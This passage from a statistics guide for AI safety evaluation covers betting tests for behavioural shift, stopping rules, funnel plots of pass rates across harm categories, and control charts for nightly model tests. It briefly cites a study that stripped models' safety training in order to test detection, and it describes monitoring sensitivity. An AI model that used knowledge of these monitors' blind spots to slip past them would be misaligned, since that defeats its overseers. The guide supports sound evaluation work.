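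Allowing for early stopping raises the maximum number of trials. For the fall from 90% to 80%, Pocock's limits raise it from 199 to about 245 per version, and O'Brien and Fleming's raise it to about 205. Pocock's limits give a better chance of stopping at the first look. For most safety tests, O'Brien and Fleming's are the better default because they add few trials if the change turns out to be small. Both sets of limits rely on the normal approximation, so they are unsuitable when each look adds only a few trials.

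### A test that allows a look after every prompt

Another kind of test lets the tester check after every trial and stop at any time. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) explain it in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and stakes part of it on each new result. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A tester who reports a change only if the money reaches 20 units therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however often they check. Statisticians call the running total an e-process and its value at any moment an e-value.

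Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use this approach to compare robot control programs. A simplified version works for two versions of a model that answer the same new prompts. The tester starts at 1 and applies one rule after each prompt:

- If the old version passes and the new one fails, multiply by 1.4.
- If the old version fails and the new one passes, multiply by 0.6.
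- If the verdicts agree, leave the total unchanged.

If the versions have the same underlying rate, a changed verdict is equally likely to go either way, so the average multiplier is 1. The tester can choose other multipliers, such as 1.5 and 0.5, as long as they average 1 and the tester sets them before seeing the next result.

In the earlier 20-prompt comparison, four verdicts got worse and one got better. The table continues that test with invented results.

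| Prompts so far | Worse | Better | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 7 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 60 | 10 | 2 | 10.4 |
| 72 | 12 | 2 | 20.4 |

The tester can stop at prompt 72 and report that the new version is worse. A one-sided McNemar test planned for exactly 60 prompts would have given p = 0.02, so being able to check the results at any time required at least 12 more prompts here.

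If the two verdicts on each prompt are unrelated, a fixed one-sided McNemar test needs about 159 prompts to detect a fall from 90% to 80% with 80% power. The betting test needs a maximum set at roughly 225 prompts to reach the same power. It stops after roughly 130 prompts on average if the fall is real, but nearly always runs to the maximum if nothing has changed. The betting test therefore suits a team that expects large changes or wants to be able to add prompts later. A team that expects no change will usually do better with a fixed number of prompts.

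The measured gap when testing stops tends to be too large, because the tester stops when the results look most extreme. A confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each trial, provides a more reliable range for the size of the change. In 95% of tests, every interval contains the true value. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one from the same data. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to build such intervals for language model evaluations, and stops testing when they reach a target precision.

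Richter and colleagues tried a more flexible betting test on three small open models. They fine-tuned the models to remove their safety training and used a program to score replies for toxicity. For the Llama model, the test detected even the least changed versions in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. It gave false alarms for unchanged models less than 5% of the time. The tester can also set a tolerance so small changes don't trigger an alarm.

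### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

A tester who wants to estimate one rate can stop when the interval around the estimate is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, AISI software that does this with Bayesian credible intervals. In nine test runs with about 200 items and ten attempts per item, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials. Scores differed from the full results by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The savings partly reflect how many repeats the original plan included, so stopping early would save much less in a 20-trial test.

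A stopping rule based on interval width can end testing too soon when failures are rare, because an unbroken run of passes makes the interval narrow. To prevent this, optstop requires an interval five times narrower when the measured success rate is below 1%, but it has no similar requirement near 100%. Safety testers should therefore record the unwanted behaviour as 1 and its absence as 0, so that the stricter requirement applies to a model that almost always passes.

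### When the budget covers only ten runs

A single task in some agent tests costs hundreds of dollars, according to Pilditch, so a tester may be able to afford only ten runs per version. If the old version completes a simulated attack in 30% of runs, the new version would have to complete it in about 88% for the formula above to give 80% power. Ten runs can show that an agent is able to do something, or that two agents perform very differently, but they can't reliably detect a moderate change. A tester with a fixed maximum number of runs can still stop early when the difference is large. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for pass/fail results, for this situation in robotics, where Snyder and colleagues put the usual budget at 10 to 60 trials.

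Partial-progress scores, such as the step counts in AISI's simulated attack, can provide more information per run. In Snyder and colleagues' comparisons, partial-progress scores cut the number of trials by up to 50% compared with the best sequential methods for pass/fail results.

The gain depends on how much the scores vary. Mythos Preview's ten runs of the 32-step attack imply a standard deviation of at least 6 steps. If the standard deviation is 8 steps, a comparison with ten runs per version has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 steps. That is still a third of the attack, though a change of that size might barely change the number of completed runs.

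Partial scores also change what the test measures. An agent that gets further on average may not complete the attack more often, and completing it may be what matters for safety. In a test of whether an agent will do something forbidden, a higher step count may mean only that the agent is more skilled, not that it is more willing. The tester should choose the scoring scale before the runs and report the pass/fail count alongside the partial scores.

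## Funnel plots for comparing many models or categories at once

Evaluators often compare the pass rates of many models, or one model's pass rates across many categories of harm. They usually rank the results, even when some come from 10 trials and others from 400. A funnel plot shows the results without ranking them. Each model or category is a point, with its pass rate on the vertical axis and its number of trials on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks the target rate, and curved lines above and below it, called control limits, mark the range where nearly all results would fall if they differed from the target only by chance. Pass rates from fewer trials vary more, so the curves start far apart and get closer together as the number of trials grows.

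### An alternative to league tables

Funnel plots come from health care. Spiegelhalter (2004) recommended them for comparing institutions such as hospitals in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance*. They have become the standard way to compare clinical outcomes in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), according to the University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*.

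A league table always puts some model or category last, even when all are equally good. Suppose 12 models all have an underlying pass rate of 90% and each gets 20 trials. There is about a four in five chance that at least one model passes all 20, and about the same chance that at least one passes 16 or fewer. The table would typically run from 100% down to 80% or lower, and a second test would put the models in a different order.

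Comparing each unit with the average is no better. Spiegelhalter (2013) points out that about half of all hospital trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals) will have "higher than expected" mortality at any time, by chance. In 2012, 80 of 142 trusts did, and he considers it absurd to label them all as outliers.

Researchers who combine the results of many studies also use funnel plots, but for a different purpose. In their plots, each point is a study, and a lopsided funnel suggests that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Readers of the hospital version check whether a point lies outside the limits.

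Using the plot for AI tests is an application of a medical method, not established practice.

### Choosing the target and drawing the limits

The target can be an external standard, such as a 90% pass rate that the developer has promised, or the pooled rate, which is all passes divided by all trials. A funnel around the pooled rate shows only which units differ from the rest. If every model fails 40% of its trials, they will all fall inside a funnel centred on 60%. A unit with many trials also pulls the pooled rate towards its own rate.

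The approximate limits for a unit with *n* trials are

p ± z × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where *p* is the target. This looks like the Wald interval, but the standard error comes from the target, not from the observed rate, so the limits don't collapse when a model passes every trial. Hospital plots usually show two pairs of limits, one about two standard errors from the target (95% limits) and one about three (99.8% limits). A point outside the inner pair is a warning, and a point outside the outer pair is an alarm.

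For a target of 90%, the lower three-sigma limit is 0.9 − 3 × √(0.09/10), or about 62%, at 10 trials and 81% at 100 trials. With 81 or fewer trials, the upper limit is at least 100%, so no result can lie above it. For a 99% target, this holds up to 891 trials. Small tests can therefore show that a model is much worse than a high target, but not that it is better.

The formula is unreliable when few failures are expected. With 10 trials, 6 passes (60%) falls below the three-sigma limit, but a model with an underlying rate of 90% passes 6 or fewer about 1.3% of the time, roughly ten times the intended 0.13%. Exact limits avoid this by adding up binomial probabilities. A count falls below the exact lower 99.8% limit only if a model on target would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing that few trials, which at 10 trials means 4 or fewer. In SciPy, `binom.interval(0.998, 10, 0.9)` returns 5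 and 10, the lowest and highest counts inside the limits.

### Twelve harm categories on one plot

Suppose a developer sets a target pass rate of 90% for each of 12 categories of harm and tests a model once on every prompt. The prompts are unrelated and the grading is reliable. The results below are invented, but the limits are exact for each number of trials.

| Category | Trials | Passes | Pass rate | Inside 95% limits | Inside 99.8% limits |
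|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials | 8 | 8 | 100% | 5–8 | 4–8 |
| Biological agents | 10 | 7 | 70% | 7–10 | 5–10 |
| Explosives | 12 | 11 | 91.7% | 8–12 | 7–12 |
| Election interference | 15 | 12 | 80% | 11–15 | 9–15 |
| Stalking | 20 | 19 | 95% | 15–20 | 13–20 |
| Medical misinformation | 30 | 26 | 86.7% | 23–30 | 21–30 |
| Drug making | 40 | 37 | 92.5% | 32–39 | 29–40 |
| Financial fraud | 60 | 47 | 78.3% | 49–58 | 46–60 |
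| Privacy violations | 100 | 91 | 91% | 84–95 | 80–98 |
| Harassment | 150 | 137 | 91.3% | 127–142 | 123–145 |
| Malware | 200 | 164 | 82% | 171–188 | 166–192 |
| Hate speech | 400 | 380 | 95% | 348–371 | 340–377 |

*The last two columns give the numbers of passes that lie inside the limits for a 90% target.*

Malware is the clearest problem, because a model with an underlying pass rate of 90% would pass 164 or fewer of 200 trials only about 0.04% of the time. Financial fraud has a lower pass rate, but it had only 60 trials, so it falls between the two lower limits and gets a warning rather than an alarm. Hate speech lies above the upper 99.8% limit, which is good evidence that the model's underlying pass rate in that category is above 90%.

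Biological agents has the lowest pass rate, but it lies inside both pairs of limits because a model on target would pass 7 or fewer of 10 trials about 7% of the time. Election interference has an 80% pass rate, and a model on target would score that low or lower 18% of the time. Nuclear materials would top a ranking with 8 passes out of 8, but a model on target would achieve that 43% of the time. Stalking has the same 95% pass rate as hate speech, but its 20 trials are too few for that rate to be evidence that the model beats the target.

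The other five categories are close to 90% and well inside the limits. In a ranking, malware would be fourth from the bottom, even though the evidence against the three categories below it is weaker.

A point inside the limits doesn't show that a category meets the target. The Clopper-Pearson interval for biological agents runs from 35% to 93%, so the underlying rate could be far below 90%. A developer who has promised at least 90% in every category needs more trials in that category before claiming to have kept the promise.

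The approximate formula would have changed two of these readings. Its lower 95% limit for 10 trials is 71.4%, so biological agents would have triggered a warning. Its lower three-sigma limit for 60 trials is 78.4%, so financial fraud, at 78.3%, would have triggered an alarm.

### Errors in drawing the limits

Some software draws the limits by computing a confidence interval around the target, as if the target were a rate observed in a sample. Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, advise against this. Control limits give a range for future results when the rate is known, whereas a confidence interval uses an observed result to give a range for an unknown rate.

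Confidence intervals and control limits can differ a good deal in small tests. For a 90% target and 10 trials, the Clopper-Pearson interval for 9 passes runs from 55.5% to 99.7%. Used as control limits, it would flag 10 passes out of 10 as unusually good, although a model on target gets that result 35% of the time. It would flag low results only at 5 or fewer passes, which a model on target has a 0.16% chance of getting, instead of the intended 2.5%.

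Seaton and Manktelow found the same imbalance in limits for hospital deaths. A hospital performing as expected should have a 2.5% chance of falling above the upper 95% limit. With 50 or fewer expected deaths, the median actual chance was 1.2% with limits from "exact" confidence intervals, 3.0% with Wald limits and 2.0% with limits from the probability distribution itself.

Even with the right distribution, the tester has to choose where to set the limit, because pass counts are whole numbers. With 10 trials and a 90% target, flagging 6 or fewer passes gives a 1.3% false alarm rate and flagging 7 or fewer gives 7.0%, but no limit gives exactly 2.5%. The table above uses the rule with the lower false alarm rate. The other rule would add biological agents to the warnings.

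Manktelow and Seaton (2012), in *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits*, tried three such rules on deaths among very premature babies in two English regions. The rule that kept the false alarm rate below 2.5% at each limit flagged no local health authorities, the rule that came as close to 2.5% as possible flagged one, and the rule that never went below 2.5% flagged three. Because the limits differ by at most one death, the choice matters mainly for small units. Manktelow and Seaton recommend choosing the rule before the analysis.

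Graded scores need their own limits. If a grader rates harmfulness from 0 to 10 and most replies score 0, the average of a small sample has a skewed distribution, and limits set at equal distances from the target give too many false alarms on the harmful side. Neuburger, Cromwell and colleagues, in *Funnel plots for comparing provider performance based on patient-reported outcome measures*, found the same problem after hip and varicose vein operations, where patients' ratings cluster near the best score. For hospitals with up to 150 operations, the false alarm rate at the outer limit was 0.2% to 0.3% instead of the intended 0.1%. They simulated better limits by drawing thousands of random samples of each size from the pooled patient data. With these limits, five of 237 hip-surgery providers counted as poor performers, down from eight.

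### Allowing for many comparisons

If 40 models all have the target rate and each has a 5% chance of falling outside the 95% limits, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. On average, two will. For the 12 categories above, the same calculation gives 46%, but with exact limits the chance is about 23% because categories with few trials rarely fall outside them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 40 units below 5%, the rate for each unit is 0.05/40, or 0.125%, which requires 99.875% limits. The usual 99.8% limits are strict enough for up to 25 units. This correction covers only comparisons with the target. A tester who also compares each of 12 models with every other needs to correct for 66 more comparisons.

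Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged units, rather than the chance of any false alarm. In the most common procedure, from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on, where *m* is the number of units. The tester then flags every unit up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold.

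| Category | Two-sided p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.0004 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| Malware | 0.0008 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 |
| Financial fraud | 0.011 | 0.0042 | 0.0125 |
| Biological agents | 0.14 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 |

Both methods flag hate speech and malware, and controlling the false discovery rate also flags financial fraud. A team that can easily run more fraud prompts will probably want that extra flag, while a team about to publish an accusation against a competitor's model should prefer Bonferroni.

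Without such an adjustment, published ratings can contain many false alarms. HealthGrades, an American rating company, gave one or five stars to hospitals outside a central 90% range, and reported 10% to 15% of hospitals in each group. Chance alone would put about 5% in each. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) conclude in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* that between a third and a half of these hospitals were false positives.

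In their work with England's hospital regulator, Spiegelhalter and colleagues preferred to control the false discovery rate. But the thresholds this method produces depend on the data and change over time, which they found hard to justify to a general audience. Keeping false positives below 10% usually led to a threshold near p = 0.001, so the regulator adopted that as a fixed threshold.

### How often the plot misses a poor performer

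Strict limits also make it harder to detect units that are truly worse. Seaton, Barker and colleagues (2013) warn in *What is the probability of detecting poorly performing hospitals using funnel plots?* that the chance of identifying a poor performer is likely to be small when few events are expected. The same is true of pass rates. The table shows how often a category with an underlying pass rate of 80% would fall below the exact limits for a 90% target. Such a category fails 20% of the time, twice the tolerated rate.

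| Trials | Below the 95% limit | Below the 99.8% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 20% | 3% |
| 40 | 41% | 9% |
| 100 | 81% | 44% |
| 200 | 97% | 83% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 99% |

With 20 trials, this category would fall inside the outer limit 97% of the time. Finding every small unit inside the funnel is therefore weak evidence that they are all on target. The tester can show this by printing the detection rates beside the plot.

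Very large units have the opposite problem, as Seaton, Barker and colleagues also point out. With 10,000 trials, the three-sigma limits are only 0.9 points from the target, so a category with an underlying rate of 89% would trigger an alarm more often than not. The limits don't show whether a one-point shortfall matters for safety.

### When too many points fall outside the limits

Sometimes too many points lie outside the limits to treat them all as exceptions. In an example from *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to the FunnelPlotR software, 25 of 54 Arizona hospitals fell outside the limits for how long patients stayed. This is overdispersion, which also arises from repeated prompts. The guide widens the limits to allow for it, which leaves nine hospitals outside.

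There are two ways to widen them. The multiplicative method assumes that the formula underestimates the chance variation within every unit by the same factor. The tester expresses each unit's distance from the target in standard errors (its z-score), squares these and takes the average, φ. The limits become

p ± z × √φ × standard error

The additive method assumes that the units have different underlying rates, spread around the target with a standard deviation τ. The limits become

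p ± z × √( standard error² + τ² )

Additive limits hardly change for small units, but for large ones they stop narrowing and run almost parallel, because more trials don't remove real differences between units. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend the additive method because it usually fits hospital data better. With either method, they first Winsorize the z-scores to reduce the influence of outliers, replacing the most extreme scores, for instance the top and bottom 10%, with the next most extreme ones.

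Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, compared multiplicative widening with two models that let hospitals' underlying rates differ. Among 88 hospitals that perform a common procedure to open blocked heart arteries, the methods together identified seven outliers, but only two were outliers under every method. The paper's printed formula for the limits omits the square root over p(1 − p), which a tester copying it would need to restore.

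### The objection to widening

Spiegelhalter and colleagues list several causes of overdispersion, including imperfect adjustment for how ill the patients were and real differences in the quality of care. Widening the funnel's limits treats the variation from all of them as normal, so it can hide the problems the plot is meant to find.

This happens in the 12-category example. Winsorizing one category at each end gives a φ of 2.3, which makes the multiplicative limits about 1.5 times as wide and moves malware from an alarm to a warning. The standard additive calculation gives a τ of 4.3 points, which puts malware inside even the 95% limits. Only financial fraud remains outside them, and only just. The model still failed 36 of 200 malware prompts, when the target allows 20, but the calculation includes that weakness in its estimate of the ordinary spread between categories.

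Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a real case in which the choice of method mattered. In the third quarter of 2006, death rates among emergency patients at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, were above the 99.8% limit with additive widening but not with multiplicative widening, which had doubled the width of the funnel. An investigation that began in 2008 found sustained excess deaths and many failures in how the trust was run.

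For a safety test, the tester should decide which variation is acceptable before widening the funnel plot's limits. If every category has to reach 90%, the limits shouldn't allow for real differences between categories, because that could hide a shortfall the test is meant to find. Related prompts make the ordinary limits too narrow even when every category is on target, so the tester should calculate the limits from the effective number of trials. If the 200 malware prompts came from 40 templates with five prompts each and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 67 independent trials, and 82% would be a warning instead of an alarm.

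Additive widening suits a different question, such as which of 40 models stands out when nobody expects them to be identical. Even then, the tester should also show the original limits, so that readers can see which models fall outside those limits but inside the wider ones.

### Testing only the worst category again

A team that sees a bad result will often fix something and rerun that category alone. The new result will probably look better even if the fix did nothing, because the category with the lowest rate has usually also had bad luck. This is regression to the mean. If 12 models all have an underlying pass rate of 90% and get 20 trials each, the lowest result averages 78%. In a new test, the same model averages 90%, an apparent gain of 12 points. The highest result averages 99%, so a company that picks the top model from such a table should expect a drop of nine points.

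In the example, if the underlying rate for biological agents is 90%, a second set of 10 trials has a 93% chance of scoring higher than the first.

A single unusual result can also distort a target. In 2004 the British government told hospital trusts to cut infections with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to common antibiotics, and based each trust's targets on its count in 2003–04. The trust in Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases in 2002–03 but only 23 in the baseline year. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases, missing its target each time, before the count fell to 17. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend a baseline from several periods, or an estimate that shrinks the observed rate towards the average.

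Such an estimate is simple to compute from the additive model:

estimate = target + (observed rate − target) × τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

With τ at 4.3 points, the estimated pass rate for biological agents rises from 70% to 87%, because 10 trials provide little information, while the rate for malware rises only from 82% to 84%. Malware now has the lower estimate of the two, which gives the team a better idea of where to look first. However, these estimates depend on τ, and 12 categories are too few to estimate it well.

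For a retest, the tester should use new prompts and leave the result that prompted the retest out of the new rate. Retesting a few unflagged categories also helps. If their pass rates rise as much as the flagged category's, the fix is probably not the reason. England's hospital regulator similarly inspected a random sample of trusts alongside those its data marked as high risk. In 2006, inspectors found that 26% of the declarations they checked in the high-risk group were wrong, compared with 13% in the random group.

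## Control charts for following one rate over time

A team that repeats a safety test every night doesn't know in advance when the pass rate might change, because a provider can update a model without changing its name and a colleague can edit the system prompt without telling anyone. A control chart helps the team notice a change by comparing each new result with limits calculated from a period when nothing had changed. Comparing each result with the previous night's would produce frequent false alarms, because both results are noisy.

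The simplest control chart for pass rates is the p-chart (p for proportion), one of the types Shewhart developed in the 1920s. It looks like a funnel plot with dates along the horizontal axis. The limits are essential, but many organisations leave them out. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of 1,488 charts used by the boards of 30 English hospital trusts, in which only 6% of the charts had limits to show the role of chance.

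### Building a p-chart

Suppose a team tests a model on 20 prompts every night, drawn fresh from a large pool so that the trials are independent. It can build the chart in five steps:

1. Run the test for a baseline period, such as 30 nights, with the same prompt pool, grader and settings throughout.
2. Pool the results to get the centre line. If the model passes 540 of the 600 trials, the centre line is 90%.
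3. Draw limits three standard errors either side, using the funnel plot formula. With 20 trials the standard error is 6.7 points, so the limits are 69.9% and 110%.
4. Check the baseline nights against these limits. If a night falls outside them and the team finds a specific cause, such as a server fault, it removes that night and recalculates.
5. Freeze the centre line and limits, and plot each new night against them.

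Benneyan calls the fourth step trial control charting and recommends repeating it until the remaining data are consistent. The team should remove only nights with a known cause. If it deletes low results just because they are low, the baseline will be too high and later nights will trigger false alarms.

The lower limit of 69.9% equals 13.98 passes in 20 trials, so the chart signals when the model passes 13 or fewer. The upper limit is above 100%, so the chart cannot signal an improvement from a single night's result.

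A small change in the baseline can shift the threshold. If the model had passed 541 baseline trials instead of 540, the lower limit would be 70.2%, and 14 passes (70%) would also count as a signal. For a model with an underlying pass rate of 90%, this change would raise the false alarm rate from about once in 420 nights to about once in 90. With so few trials per night, the team should write the threshold as a number of passes and calculate its exact false alarm rate from the binomial distribution.

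### How long the chart takes to signal

The usual measure of a control chart is its average run length, the mean number of trials or reporting periods before it signals. This should be long when the underlying rate hasn't changed and short when it has. For a simple threshold, the average run length is 1 divided by the chance of a signal in each period.

| Underlying pass rate | Chance of a signal each night | Average nights to a signal | Chance of a signal within a week |
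|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 0.24% | 419 | 2% |
| 85% | 2.2% | 46 | 14% |
| 80% | 8.7% | 12 | 47% |
| 70% | 39% | 2.6 | 97% |
| 60% | 75% | 1.3 | over 99.9% |

*20 independent trials a night; the chart signals at 13 or fewer passes.*

The chart quickly detects a fall in the pass rate to 60%, but it takes about 12 nights on average to detect a fall to 80%, which doubles the failure rate. In about 7% of cases, it still has not detected the smaller fall after 30 nights.

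False alarms are 419 nights apart on average, but the gaps vary widely, and the chance of at least one in a year is 58%. A team that keeps a separate chart for each of 12 harm categories should expect a false alarm about every 35 nights across all the charts.

### Run rules

A p-chart with a single threshold ignores patterns. Ten nights in a row at 16 passes would never trigger a signal, although a model with an underlying rate of 90% would almost never produce them. Run rules add signals for such patterns. Neuburger and colleagues use a common set, in which the chart signals if any of these occurs:

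- one point outside the three-sigma limits
- two out of three consecutive points outside the two-sigma limits
- eight consecutive points on the same side of the centre line

In the 20-trial example, the lower two-sigma limit is 76.6%, so 15 or fewer passes on two nights out of three would be a signal. With all three rules, the chart detects a fall to 80% in under 6 nights on average instead of 12. False alarms also become more common, at about one in 170 nights instead of one in 420.

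Raising the threshold to 14 passes would detect the same fall in about 5 nights, but with a false alarm every 89 nights. The run rules are therefore a better way to speed up detection than a tighter limit. Each extra rule adds false alarms, though, so the team should choose its rules before it starts rather than add one whenever it sees a suspicious pattern.

The eight-point rule is unreliable when the pass rate is close to 100%. With an underlying rate of 99%, a model passes all 20 trials on 82% of nights, and each of those results is above the centre line. A run of eight would then falsely signal an improvement about every 22 nights.

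### Charts that count individual trials

A p-chart reduces each night's results to one number, and only its run rules use results from earlier nights. Three other charts use the sequence of individual results.

The g-chart plots the number of passes between one failure and the next, so a rising line means that failures are getting rarer. Its centre line is the average gap *g*, and its limits are

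g ± 3 × √( g(g + 1) )

With a 10% failure rate, the average gap between failures is 9 passes and the upper limit is 37.5, so 38 passes in a row would signal an improvement. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart can't signal a decline. Even the shortest possible gap, two failures in a row, would occur after 10% of failures by chance.

*SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a textbook chapter on these methods, gives an example of 2,193 births, in 16 of which the baby showed signs of having lacked oxygen. On a p-chart of two-week periods, the lower limit was zero, so a single period could not show improvement. On the chapter's g-chart, 518 consecutive births without a case would show improvement.

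Gaps between failures are highly skewed, so three-sigma limits give too many false alarms. At a 10% failure rate, about 1.8% of gaps reach 38 passes by chance, which triggers a false alarm about once every 550 trials. Neuburger and colleagues had to widen the limits to six sigma at that failure rate to reduce false alarms to about one in 10,000 trials.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a running estimate of the pass rate that gives recent trials more weight. After each trial, the tester updates it:

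new estimate = λ × result + (1 − λ) × old estimate

where the result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Neuburger and colleagues set λ at 0.01, so the latest trial has a weight of 1%, and a trial 100 places earlier has a weight of 0.4%. After the first few hundred trials, the limits settle at

p ± L × √( p(1 − p) × λ / (2 − λ) )

For a 10% failure rate, they use an L of 3.3, which puts the limits about 7 percentage points above and below the baseline. In the nightly test, the chart would signal when the running estimate of the pass rate fell below 83%. Unlike the g-chart, the EWMA can be read directly as a current pass rate.

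### The CUSUM

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence that the failure rate has risen from its baseline *p* to a specified higher rate. The tester sets the higher rate with an odds ratio (OR), where 2 means a doubling of the odds of failure. The total starts at zero and changes after every trial:

- after a failure, add log(OR) − log(1 + p(OR − 1))
- after a pass, subtract log(1 + p(OR − 1))
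- if the total falls below zero, reset it to zero

With a 10% baseline and an odds ratio of 2, the higher failure rate is 18.2%. A failure is 1.82 times as likely at 18.2% as at 10%, so it adds the natural logarithm of 1.82, which is 0.60. A pass is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts 0.10.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
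| Result | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Total | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 1.91 |

Resetting the total at zero prevents a long run of passes from pushing it so low that a later decline would be hidden. Four failures in ten trials bring the total to 1.91, and the chart signals when the total crosses a limit the tester has chosen.

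The right limit depends on the baseline. The textbook chapter uses a default of 3.5, which it describes as suitable for failure rates of around 1%. At a 10% failure rate, a limit of 3.5 would give a false alarm roughly every 1,500 trials, or 75 nights. A direct calculation doesn't support the figure of 9,300 trials that Neuburger and colleagues list for the same limit and baseline. Raising the limit to about 5.2 reduces false alarms to roughly one every 440 nights, about the same rate as on the p-chart without run rules.

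With that limit, the CUSUM takes about 110 trials on average, or between 5 and 6 nights, to detect a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%, compared with 12 nights for the p-chart. It is about as fast as the p-chart with run rules but gives fewer than half as many false alarms. If a model passed exactly 16 of 20 trials every night, the CUSUM would also signal by the seventh night at the latest.

To detect improvement as well, the tester runs a second CUSUM with an odds ratio of 0.5. At a 10% baseline failure rate, each pass adds about 0.05 and each failure subtracts about 0.64.

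### Comparing the charts at equal false alarm rates

Any chart can detect changes faster if it is set to give more false alarms, so a fair comparison must hold the false alarm rate constant. Neuburger and colleagues set all four charts to give a false alarm about once in 10,000 patients, then calculated the average number of patients each chart needed to detect a change. Their p-chart included the three run rules and used periods of 200, 100 or 50 patients, depending on the baseline. The table restates their event rates as pass rates.

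| Change in pass rate | p-chart | EWMA | CUSUM | g-chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 98% | 1,000 | 990 | 750 | – |
| 99% to 97% | 600 | 350 | 320 | – |
| 99% to 99.5% | – | – | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 90% to 85% | 400 | 400 | 330 | – |
| 90% to 80% | 200 | 170 | 70 | – |
| 90% to 95% | 500 | 520 | 270 | 690 |
| 50% to 35% | 200 | 250 | 110 | – |
| 50% to 25% | 100 | 160 | 50 | – |
| 50% to 65% | 200 | 250 | 110 | 500 |

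*Average number of trials to a signal. A dash means that the chart can't detect the change at these settings.*

The CUSUM detected the change fastest in every row. Its figure of 70 for a fall from 90% to 80% looks too low for the stated false alarm rate. The calculation above gives about 110, which would still be the fastest in that row. The EWMA was clearly faster than the p-chart for a fall from 99% to 97%, but slower at a 50% baseline.

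Neuburger and colleagues also plotted deaths after bowel cancer surgery at a hospital with about 30 operations a month and a baseline death rate of 3%. The CUSUM signalled an increase in month 9 and the EWMA in month 12. The p-chart signalled in month 13, and only because eight points in a row were above the baseline.

The p-chart and the EWMA could not detect an improvement in the pass rate from 99% to 99.5%, because their lower limits for the failure rate were zero and a failure rate cannot fall below zero. To show that a patch has improved an already high pass rate, a developer therefore needs a CUSUM, a g-chart or far more trials per period.

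A p-chart is poorly suited to a nightly test of 20 trials when the pass rate is near 100%. At a 99% baseline, the three-sigma limit is 92.3%, so 18 passes would trigger a signal, and false alarms would occur about once every 59 nights. If the team lowers the threshold to 17 passes, false alarms become very rare, but a fall to 98% takes about 141 nights to detect. The CUSUM's 750 trials would take about 38 nights. That is still slow because failures this rare provide little evidence per night on any chart.

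Pooling several nights into one point makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. For a 90% baseline, Neuburger and colleagues found that periods of 30 trials gave a false alarm every 2,190 trials and detected a fall to 80% in 120 trials. Periods of 100 trials gave a false alarm every 9,800 trials and took 200 trials to detect the same fall. They suggest a p-chart with short periods for a team that can investigate every signal with little effort, and a CUSUM or EWMA chart with few false alarms for safety results that the public will see.

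### Baselines that are too short or keep moving

The run lengths above assume the team knows the baseline rate exactly. A baseline estimated from 30 nights of 20 trials has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, but one estimated from five nights has a standard error of 3 points. If the underlying rate is 90%, there is a 6% chance the model will pass 95 or more of the 100 trials in a five-night baseline. An estimated baseline of 95% would put the threshold at 16 passes, and false alarms would come about every 7 or 8 nights. There is also a 7% chance of 85 or fewer passes. With an estimated baseline of 85%, the threshold would be 12 passes, and the chart would take about 31 nights to detect a fall to 80%.

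Some teams avoid choosing a baseline period by comparing each night with the previous 30. After a sudden drop, such a chart has 30 nights to signal before its baseline contains only nights at the lower rate. If the rate falls gradually, the limits fall with it. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes the same trade-off for groups of interacting AI agents, where a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning and a moving one can miss drift that is slow enough. For a safety test of a model that is supposed to stay the same, the fixed baseline is better because the team wants to know about any drift.

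### Changes in the test itself

A change in the prompts or the grader can make the chart signal even when the model hasn't changed. If a new grader wrongly fails 5% of the replies that the old one passed, the reported pass rate falls from 90% to 85.5%, and the p-chart will signal about every 54 nights instead of every 420. The team should mark each change on the chart and start a new baseline. If it has kept the old replies, it can recalculate the baseline by running the new grader on them, without waiting another 30 nights.

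Many teams send the same 20 prompts every night, which makes the binomial limits wrong in a different way. Suppose a model always passes 16 of the prompts and passes the other 4 half the time, so it averages 18 passes, or 90%. If an update makes it always fail two of the prompts it used to always pass, the average falls to 80%, but the count can't fall below 14, so a chart with a threshold of 13 passes will never signal the drop.

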